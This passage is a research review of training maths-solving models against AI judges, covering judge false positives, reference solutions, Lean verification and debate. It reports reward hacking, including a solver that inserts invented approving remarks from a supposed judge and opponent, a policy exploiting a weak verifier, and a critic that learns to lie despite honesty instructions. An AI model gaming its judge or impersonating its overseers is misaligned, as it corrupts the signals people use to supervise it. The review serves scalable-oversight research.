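The table gives the policy's percentage scores at each stage. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs on the first two benchmarks, while IMO-AnswerBench has final answers that can be checked against an answer key.

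| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the improvement on IMO-ProofBench. Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench, but Gemini 3 Pro had also written the marking schemes used in training, so part of that gain could reflect Gemini's preferences. The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench can't come from errors the judges share. It may still overstate how much mathematics the policy learned, because after imitation the policy often failed to finish its answers, and reinforcement learning made them shorter.

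One experienced member of the team also read proofs of 14 problems. This evaluator found no clear evidence of reward hacking and agreed with Gemini on most problems, but gave zero to a geometry proof that Gemini had given full marks. The proof first used *D* for a point, then for the constant γ² + Δ², and later treated *D*² as equal to the same constant. Another proof applied an inequality for convex functions to the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is not convex for negative inputs. The policy had calculated the function's first derivative and called it the second to show that the function was convex. The evaluator thought the automated verifier had missed this error too. For one long coordinate proof, the evaluator trusted Gemini's verdict, so the human check was not fully independent.

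### Gains confirmed by answer keys

The clearest evidence that a policy can learn from a judge without references comes from competitions with numerical answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 problems whose answers were too complicated for a matching program to check. Its method, RLLM, uses a language model that reasons before giving a reward. This judge scored each mathematics solution separately, but compared responses with each other for open-ended chat.

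The main judge was Qwen3-32B. Before using it, the researchers trained it on 18,774 of the policy's solutions, which gpt-oss-120b had labelled correct or incorrect. The table shows the policy's average score on five competitions after training with different judges, none of which saw a reference.

| Judge | Policy's average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.7 |
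| Best reward model without reasoning | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's solutions | 43.4 |

The gain of about eight points is substantial, but most of it doesn't depend on training the judge. The policy rewarded by the trained Qwen3-32B scored 1.5 points higher than the one rewarded by the prompted version, and nearly all of that lead came from one competition. On the other four, the two policies averaged 45.9% and 45.7% respectively, up from 38.2% before training. Training the judge on other models' solutions made it more accurate on those solutions but a slightly worse source of rewards than the untrained judge.

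Giving the judge references had surprisingly little effect on the policy. References made the prompted judge 16 percentage points more accurate on a test set, but a policy trained with a judge that had been trained to use them averaged 43.2%, about the same as without references. Some of the extra errors a judge makes without references may have been close enough to random that the policy could still learn.

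In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems with different judges. The problems had complicated answers, and the judges saw the correct answer. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the policy's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 12.5% to 22.7%. With a specialised verifier of 1.5 billion parameters, it fell to 0.4%, which suggests that the policy had found a way to exploit the verifier on these harder answers. The verifier had agreed with human labels on 83% of a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 95% for gpt-oss-120b. It worked well on training problems with simpler, mostly numerical answers, where the policy reached 25.0% on the examination.

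### What separates the successes from the failures

Access to references does not explain why some judges worked. The small verifier in that experiment had references, as did the fine-tuned verifier that accepted stray characters and meaningless text in Huang and colleagues' study. DeepSeek's verifier and the best judge in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments had no references. Retraining the judge during the run doesn't explain it either, since only DeepSeek clearly did this, and the policies in the other two projects improved with a fixed judge.

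The judges behind the confirmed gains all reasoned before giving a verdict, while those in Wang's experiments answered with a single word and produced no detectable improvement. Aggarwal and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning matters more than size, because Qwen3-1.7B was a more useful judge than Llama-3.1-8B, a model more than four times its size. But the two models differ in other ways, and reasoning alone is not enough. The verifier exploited in Huang and colleagues' work came from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges gave high marks to refusals. The largest gains came with judges that could reason at length and were either much larger than the policy or specially trained.

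The choice of training problems probably helped too. The QED-Nano team removed problems on which none of the original model's attempts succeeded, and Moshkov and colleagues kept only those that their model had solved in one to three of four attempts. Leaving out problems the policy can't solve reduces the rare mistaken acceptances that GRPO weights heavily. Both teams used model judges to decide which attempts had succeeded, so some unsolvable problems may have remained.

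False positive rates in Wang's experiments rose sharply within 50 steps, while Aggarwal and colleagues trained for up to 1,000, so short runs are not the main explanation. But Liu and colleagues' most successful policy needed 700 to 1,000 steps before its marks from the judge rose sharply, so a judge that stays reliable throughout one run could still fail in a longer one.

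## Giving the judge an independent basis for its verdict

A judge can read a solution and decide whether it looks right, or it can work out its own answer and compare the two. Zhou's study of models trained on their own verdicts tested both approaches.

### A model trained on its own approval

In Zhou's main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each training problem from GSM8K and then judged them without a reference. Zhou trained the model on pairs of these answers using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair. The preferred answer was one the model had accepted as judge, and the other was one it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems.

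The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the policy's accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge, not the training method.

Other models also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training. The table shows the false positive rates and the Youden index (J). The panel in the last row accepts an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all do.

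| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the policy) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Panel of three families | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

These figures come from the panel's best run. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

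The panel was barely stricter than its strictest member. If the three judges' errors had been unrelated, the panel would still have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. Most of the failure therefore came from the judges' high individual error rates, and the rest from the overlap between their errors. According to Zhou, all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so training that makes wrong answers more plausible raises every judge's acceptance rate at once. No vote can correct for that if an extra approval always counts in a solution's favour. Naik and colleagues did improve a judge by voting over varied prompts, but nobody had trained a policy against it. When Zhou trained the policy directly against the three-family panel, the panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and an outside judge's rose from 56% to 85%.

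### Two limits on the damage

The pass rate can exceed the policy's accuracy, *s*, by at most 1 − *s*. Subtracting *s* from the earlier formula for the pass rate gives a gap of

(1 − *s*)*f* − *s*(1 − *a*),

where *a* and *f* are the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions. The gap reaches 1 − *s* when the judge accepts everything. The policy's accuracy was 0.209 before training, which puts the limit at 0.791, and the gap reached 0.735.

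Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. In a run where the policy could reason, its accuracy started at 84%, and the gap reached only 9 percentage points. The judge was still poor, accepting 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the gap was smaller because the policy gave fewer wrong answers.

If a judge writes its own answer without using the policy's and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only if it has reached the same wrong answer itself. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on the problems that the policy got wrong. Making the policy's working more persuasive can't raise this limit, though a policy could still learn to give the wrong answers that the judge tends to reach.

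The Qwen3-4B judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its false positive rate should be at most roughly 7% if it works independently. When told to solve each problem before scoring and to reject when unsure, it still had a false positive rate of 0.719 on a sample of 128 problems. That is ten times the limit, which means the judge wasn't working independently. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's solution still in view, and the rate fell to 0.012. The rate was about the same on the full test set when the judge solved the problems without seeing the policy's solutions, and that version accepted 97% of the correct answers.

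Zhou attributes the difference to *anchoring*, meaning that seeing a solution pulls the judge's own working towards it. Once the judge has written down its own answer, the verdict depends only on whether two numbers match. Adding more judges to a vote doesn't remove the anchoring, because they all see the same solution.

The experiments don't fully separate the effect of the judge's independence from the effect of how much it reasons. The ordinary judge had to reply within 256 tokens and give its score before its explanation. In later runs with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved the problems itself could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. Part of the improvement probably came from letting the judge reason at all. The main result also comes from pairing a policy that solves 21% of the problems with a judge that solves 93%, although they started as the same model.

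### Where an answer of its own doesn't help

The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming tasks, where a policy wrote 16 programs for each task, the judge picked one, and hidden tests checked the choice. When a judge with 8 billion parameters committed to its own solution first, the gap between its approval rate and the true success rate fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

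An independent judge also rejects correct solutions whenever its own answer is wrong. On easy problems like those in GSM8K, this removes few correct solutions, but on hard ones it could remove most of the correct solutions that a policy needs to learn from. When Zhou used the judge's own answers as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve. Training with the answer key had added only about 3 points, so this setup could not have shown much improvement under any reward.

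A proof has no single answer that the judge can compare with its own. The judge can write its own proof, but another valid proof may use a completely different argument. Even when a problem has a single answer, comparing answers doesn't check the working, so a judge that does only this would accept a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes.

### When judge and policy make the same mistake

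The less often the judge is right, the more its reliability depends on whether its wrong answers match the policy's. In Zhou's full test, the false positive rate of 0.012, against a limit of 0.07, suggests that about one in six of the judge's mistakes matched the policy's. This estimate is rough because the judge may be less than 93% accurate on the problems the policy gets wrong. The answers were also numbers, so two wrong answers could easily differ. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so a judge that is wrong 30% of the time would accept 30% of the policy's wrong answers.

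Models share mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer, or have the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. If that continues, a better judge will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be more likely to match the policy's.

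Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much the overlap matters when two models judge the same true-or-false claims. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one judge accepted 10% of false claims and another accepted 5%, then 0.5% of false claims would be accepted by both, provided the judges' errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, the average that the study found for models' written verdicts, both would accept 2.1% of false claims.

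A common remedy is to take the second judge from another model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using classifiers that extract a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different families lowered the correlation between the two judges from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the second judge's accuracy seems to matter more than its family. However, the claims were fixed, and errors may overlap more when one model judges another's own solutions.

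Researchers can find some shared errors without gold labels. If two judges both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so there was no contradiction to detect.

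### A reference solution, right or wrong

A reference solution lets the judge compare a model's work with a solution that the judge didn't have to produce itself. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used references to reward partial progress on problems that a 4-billion-parameter policy had failed to solve in 64 attempts. The policy never saw the references. The judge scored the policy's working from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the reference, and was instructed not to fill in missing steps or correct mistakes.

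The researchers tested how much the judges relied on the references by having them score the same solutions with the correct reference, with no reference, and with the solution to a different problem. The table gives J on mathematics problems, calculated from the paper's average error rates.

| Judge | Correct reference | No reference | Reference for another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
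| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The smallest judge was useless in every condition. For the others, a correct reference more than doubled J, while increasing their size from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters made almost no difference. With the wrong reference, they did no better than chance. A judge that ignored the mismatched reference could have kept a J of 0.2 or more, so these judges seem to have relied on the reference without checking whether it fitted the problem. An error in a reference is therefore likely to cause an error in the reward.

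The references mattered much less for programming. There, the 4-billion-parameter judge's average error rate was between 8% and 10% in all three conditions, probably because it could trace what the code does.

Xiang and colleagues also used the 4-billion-parameter judge to train a policy with 8 billion parameters. The policy's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.4% to 31.0%, compared with 24.9% after training on final answers alone. Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from even when every attempt gets the answer wrong. However, this doesn't show a weak judge supervising a strong policy, because the smaller model scored 46.5% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination before any of this training, while the larger one, with its reasoning mode switched off, scored 19.4%.

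### Checking a proof in pieces

A judge without a reference solution can still be given a narrower question. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as a series of short modules in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the modules it relies on are correct. Finally, the model decides which of the reported faults are serious enough to count.

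In a faulty proof for a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, for example, an early result shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma wrongly infers from this that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the early result but contains numbers of both signs. The rewritten proof put the earlier result and the later argument in one short module, and the judge found the mismatch.

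The researchers compared this method with ordinary judging by the same model on three sets of proofs:

| Proofs | Ordinary judging | Checking in modules |
|---|---|---|
| 200 contest proofs, eight runs | Found about 90% of wrong steps | Found about as many, with 28% fewer false alarms |
| 100 research papers with 109 known errors, eight runs | Missed roughly 40% of the errors or more | Missed fewer, but still roughly 40% |
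| 16 AI-written research proofs with 24 errors, one run | Found 54% of the errors | Found 66% of the errors |

The difference in the last row is about three errors. Precision in that row was almost the same, at 76% for ordinary judging and 77% for the modules. On the contest proofs, even grading the rewritten proof in one go worked better than grading the original, so some of the benefit comes from spelling out the premises rather than from checking the pieces separately.

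The same model rewrites the proof and checks the modules, so the method doesn't make the judge independent of its own mistakes. If the model accepts a false lemma, it will probably still accept it when the lemma stands alone. The rewriting can also repair a gap in the original without anyone noticing. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk by having the model compare the two versions and correct any differences, but they suggest that training policies to write proofs in modules from the start would be better.

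### Testing a solution by what follows from it

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, test whether a solution helps a model solve related problems, rather than judging the solution directly. They show a solver model the original question and one candidate solution, then ask it a similar question whose answer they know. The candidate's score is the share of these attempts that succeed. They reason that a correct solution contains a method that carries over, while a wrong one misleads the solver or gives it nothing to use.

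One problem reduces to counting the "left cells" of a certain group, which are classes of its elements. There are 11,504. A wrong solution reduces the problem correctly but counts a different set of objects and gets 170. The related question asks for the same quantity for another group, so a solver that follows the wrong solution is likely to miscount there too.

The researchers tested the method on 70 research-level problems and used 122 variants of them as the related questions. Each problem had an expert's solution and nine model-written ones, four correct and five wrong. When gpt-oss-120b served as an ordinary judge, the top-ranked solution was correct 67.2% of the time, and the AUC was 0.714. When the same model served as the solver, these figures rose to 76.3% and 0.796. Both methods used 64 runs per solution, so the improvement didn't come from extra computation.

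The researchers also examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge had scored above average but the new method had scored below average. Of these, 71% lacked important steps. A judge may fill in a missing step, as gpt-oss-120b did with incomplete olympiad proofs, but a solver facing a new problem has to be able to reproduce that step.

The method loses its advantage on easy problems, because the solver gets the related question right whatever it has been shown. On a set of contest problems, the smaller gpt-oss-20b chose a correct solution 93.5% of the time as an ordinary judge, but only 85.6% of the time with the new method. Related questions with known answers are also expensive. The people who wrote the research problems received about $600 for each package of a problem, its variants and their solutions. Model-written variants worked too, but the gold labels in that test also came from models,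 which makes the evidence weaker. Son and colleagues used the scores only to rank solutions, so nobody yet knows how well they would work as a reward.

### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof checker such as Lean gives the most protection when the developer fixes the formal statement in advance and the policy writes its proof in Lean. A wrong proof then fails, however convincing it looks, unless the checker has a bug. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists what else a reader should confirm: the code compiles, the build includes the proof, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the theorem is the one its author claims to have proved. The axiom check is needed because Lean also lets users add false axioms or skip parts of a proof.

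That last condition takes the most judgment. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so this version is false, because *a*, *b* and *c* can all be zero.

People would quickly notice a translation mistake that makes a theorem false, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows both kinds with the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. One faulty version leaves out "nonempty" and is false. Another reverses the order of "there exists" and "for all", so it means only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since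 the two points can be the same. Current translation systems accept both versions as valid output.

In advanced mathematics, even reading the statement of a theorem can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formally verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but understanding its main theorem requires understanding about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. Xena reports that of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

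When a model translates the statement, Lean can confirm only that the result is well formed. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5.2 agent translated 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 198 of the translations, but human reviewers found that at least 54 of those had the wrong meaning. In a version without the agent's other tools, showing the model Lean's error messages raised the number of well-formed translations from 54 to 203, but the number of those that failed a check of their meaning also rose, from 9 to 76. As happens when a judge is used in training, repeated attempts to pass the check produced more wrong output that passed.

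Newer models make far fewer of these errors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of about 95% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now judging whether the translations kept the original meaning, rejected 54 of them, but a review by stronger models found only four real errors among the 54. The review did not cover the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Zhang and colleagues point out that as the work improves, a smaller share of a judge's rejections are correct. If a judge errs 10% of the time in each direction, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% of the translations are wrong. Even with formal checking, a judge or a human reader therefore still has to compare the translation with the original statement, although this is usually less work than checking a long proof.

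### When the written proof is not the one that Lean checked

Using Lean to grade a proof written in ordinary language adds another risk, because a model has to translate the argument as well as the statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true, but a developer who graded the written proof by the Lean result would have wrongly marked it correct.

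Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but doesn't verify every step of the written one.

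Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it doesn't require a formal proof to follow the original argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) therefore adds separate tests of whether a formal proof follows the written one, including whether its steps come in the same order and use the same earlier results. Software can check both of these, but human experts have to decide whether each step means the same thing as in the written proof.

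Translation tends to go wrong on incorrect steps, where a grader most needs it to be faithful. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students write proofs, experts found that the formal version misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and Lean would not accept the step until the system corrected the error. The system did so despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

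A failed translation into Lean isn't good evidence that a proof is wrong, because Lean's libraries don't yet cover all of mathematics. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) gave models written proofs of 341 advanced results to formalise. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether the model could build the missing definitions and lemmas. Rewarding only proofs that are successfully formalised would therefore leave some correct proofs unrewarded, mainly in subjects that the libraries cover poorly.

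## Debate before a judge

A debate gives the judge an opponent's objections to check a solution against, so nobody has to supply a reference solution, related questions or a proof checker. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning.

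One example is counting primes. Suppose a debater claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The debater has to split the claim into counts for 1–500 and 501–1,000 that add up to 169, so at least one count is false. Say the debater gives 95 and 74. The first is right, so the opponent challenges the second, and the debater has to split that range too. After about ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Until then, the judge only has to check that the counts add up. A debater who starts with 168 can't lose, because every count it gives along the way is true.

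The full reason for an answer may be a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both sides choose their moves well, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Suppose one model makes a statement *x*, the other replies with *y*, and the judge applies a quick test *H* to the question *q* and both statements. The first model can be sure of winning exactly when

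∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some statement survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more alternations of "there exists" and "for all". Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play and enough rounds, a judge limited to fast computation can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge that only checks one model's answer can decide problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

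That theorem assumes perfect players, which language models are not. The argument depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as something to test in each setting. Training also has to find good play, and the judge has to be able to follow the last step and not simply rule by its prior beliefs. The disagreement also has to shrink to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues imagine debaters narrowing a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long to a single inference, but even that inference may use concepts the judge doesn't know. The honest debater may also need far more computation than it has, a problem that *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses with protocols in which an honest debater with limited computation can win.

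### Early experiments with weak judges

In a small first experiment, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and showed it six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

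Language models gave similar results when the judge lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed the quotations. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. In *consultancy*, where one model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, more persuasive models made the judges less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters raised accuracy by a further 4 percentage points.

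A judge of mathematics usually sees the whole solution, so an opposing debater can't help by revealing hidden text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including a version of GSM8K with two possible answers. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, on all nine. But consultancy was easy to beat, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it did little or no better with a debate than when it answered the question alone.

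In a variant, the models chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right or wrong answer, so rewards from this judge would have reinforced the model's existing mistakes. The judge accepted the model's wrong choices less often when an opponent was present. This was a reason to expect debate to help more in training than in a single round of judging, but the study didn't train any models.

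### Training a policy with a critic

Two years later, Kenton and colleagues ran the training experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the researchers kept half for testing. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

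The policy wrote a solution as solver, then argued against it as critic. It could reason privately at length in both roles, but the judge saw only the solution and the critique. The judge decided eight times whether the final answer was correct, and each role's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared this method with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with using the answer key as the reward.

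Accuracy on the test problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. The performance gap recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45,

or 45%. The whole gap is less than five points, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the recovery would have been 37% or 57%. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really the higher of the two, but they consider this overconfident, because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

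The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely correlated with the truth as before. A developer would need gold labels to stop the run without a critic at its 72.6% peak, but a developer with enough gold labels could train on them directly. Without gold labels, the useful figure is the policy's accuracy when training stops.

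But debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

### What the policy learned with and without an opponent

Without a critic, the solver began to write remarks that appeared to come from the judge or an opponent. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

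In one example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in that order during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, letter 8 is done, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver's solution counted 2⁷ = 128, since each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, and treated letter 9 as always coming next. But letter 9 may already be done, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704. The solution also included invented comments from an opponent who could find no flaw and a judge who approved the logic, and the real judge accepted the solution.

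Such tricks seem to carry over easily to new problems. The policy's reward was much higher on its training problems than on new ones when it came from the answer key, but the gap was smaller when it came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts but didn't develop the impersonations. One problem amounts to finding positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, with a product of 1, that minimise (*a* + *b* + *c*)(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*) when the two factors add up to 8. The solver treated the three numbers as roots of a cubic equation and found the smallest value of *a* + *b* + *c* at which the cubic's derivative has a real root. That condition is necessary but not sufficient for the cubic to have three real roots. The critic pointed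 out that at this value the cubic has only one real root, so no such numbers exist. The solver's minimum was about 15.86, and the true one is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. The judge ruled against the solution and, as debate is supposed to allow, needed to check only one claim about one equation.

Other critiques were less useful. The critic learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number could be complex, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Most runs prompted the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode these instructions. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues accept this in principle. They explain that a developer would keep only the solver's first answer after training, so it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the solver improves.

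The solver's instructions also made little difference in the end. When the researchers told the solver to hide a mistake in its work and give a wrong final answer, accuracy started much lower but reached about the same peak, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. This is a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a learned tendency.

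### Word limits and rebuttals

Debate worked only after the researchers limited what the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. A judge that rejects nearly everything has a J close to zero, so the solver learns very little from it. The critic also has the advantage of moving second, so it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

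The researchers therefore reduced the critic's reward when a critique exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. Khan and colleagues had also imposed word limits, because their judges favoured longer arguments.

The limit may also keep out good objections. A hundred words were enough to refute the claim about the cubic, but may not be enough to explain a subtle error in a long proof. Irving and colleagues also wanted short statements, but their debates can have many rounds, so a debater can develop a complicated objection step by step, which a single short critique doesn't allow.

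Kenton and colleagues added a round in which the solver answered the critique. With the ordinary judge, this rebuttal made no difference. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts stayed accurate longest with a critique and a rebuttal, next longest with a critique alone, and shortest with neither. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the solver trained against the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained against the ordinary judge without a rebuttal.

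The weakened judge was easy to mislead. Critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. A rebuttal lets the solver correct such claims, and the judge seemed to pay more attention to mathematical details after reading one. Greater civility doesn't explain this improvement, because the rebuttals also contained accusations and text in all capitals.

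### What failed

Some simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterwards. Barkallah and colleagues found that checking a proof in pieces helped a judge, but in their work a separate step rewrote the proof after it was finished. The solver here had to work within the format while solving the problem, which may have interfered with its reasoning.

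Preliminary runs with a fixed critic model did no better than the judge alone, and neither did runs that allowed draws. The researchers conclude that the critic must be trained alongside the solver.

The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different conclusion in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), which imitates training by selecting among samples. For each of 28 questions, covering programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The researchers then measured the effect of selecting more strongly for solutions that convinced a weaker judge, and for critiques that defeated those solutions. On the programming and Lean tasks, adding a critic made the judge less likely to reward wrong solutions, but selecting stronger critiques had no measurable further effect. A rebuttal improved results on the programming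 tasks and puzzles but worsened them on the Lean proofs. On the Lean proofs, giving the solver more room to think helped more than debate did.

These results don't rule out a benefit from training the critic. Selecting among 50 samples is weak compared with a long training run, in which a policy has time to find arguments that a fixed critic never answers. The judge in this experiment also gave its verdict in a single token. The critics had no private reasoning, so they sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one.

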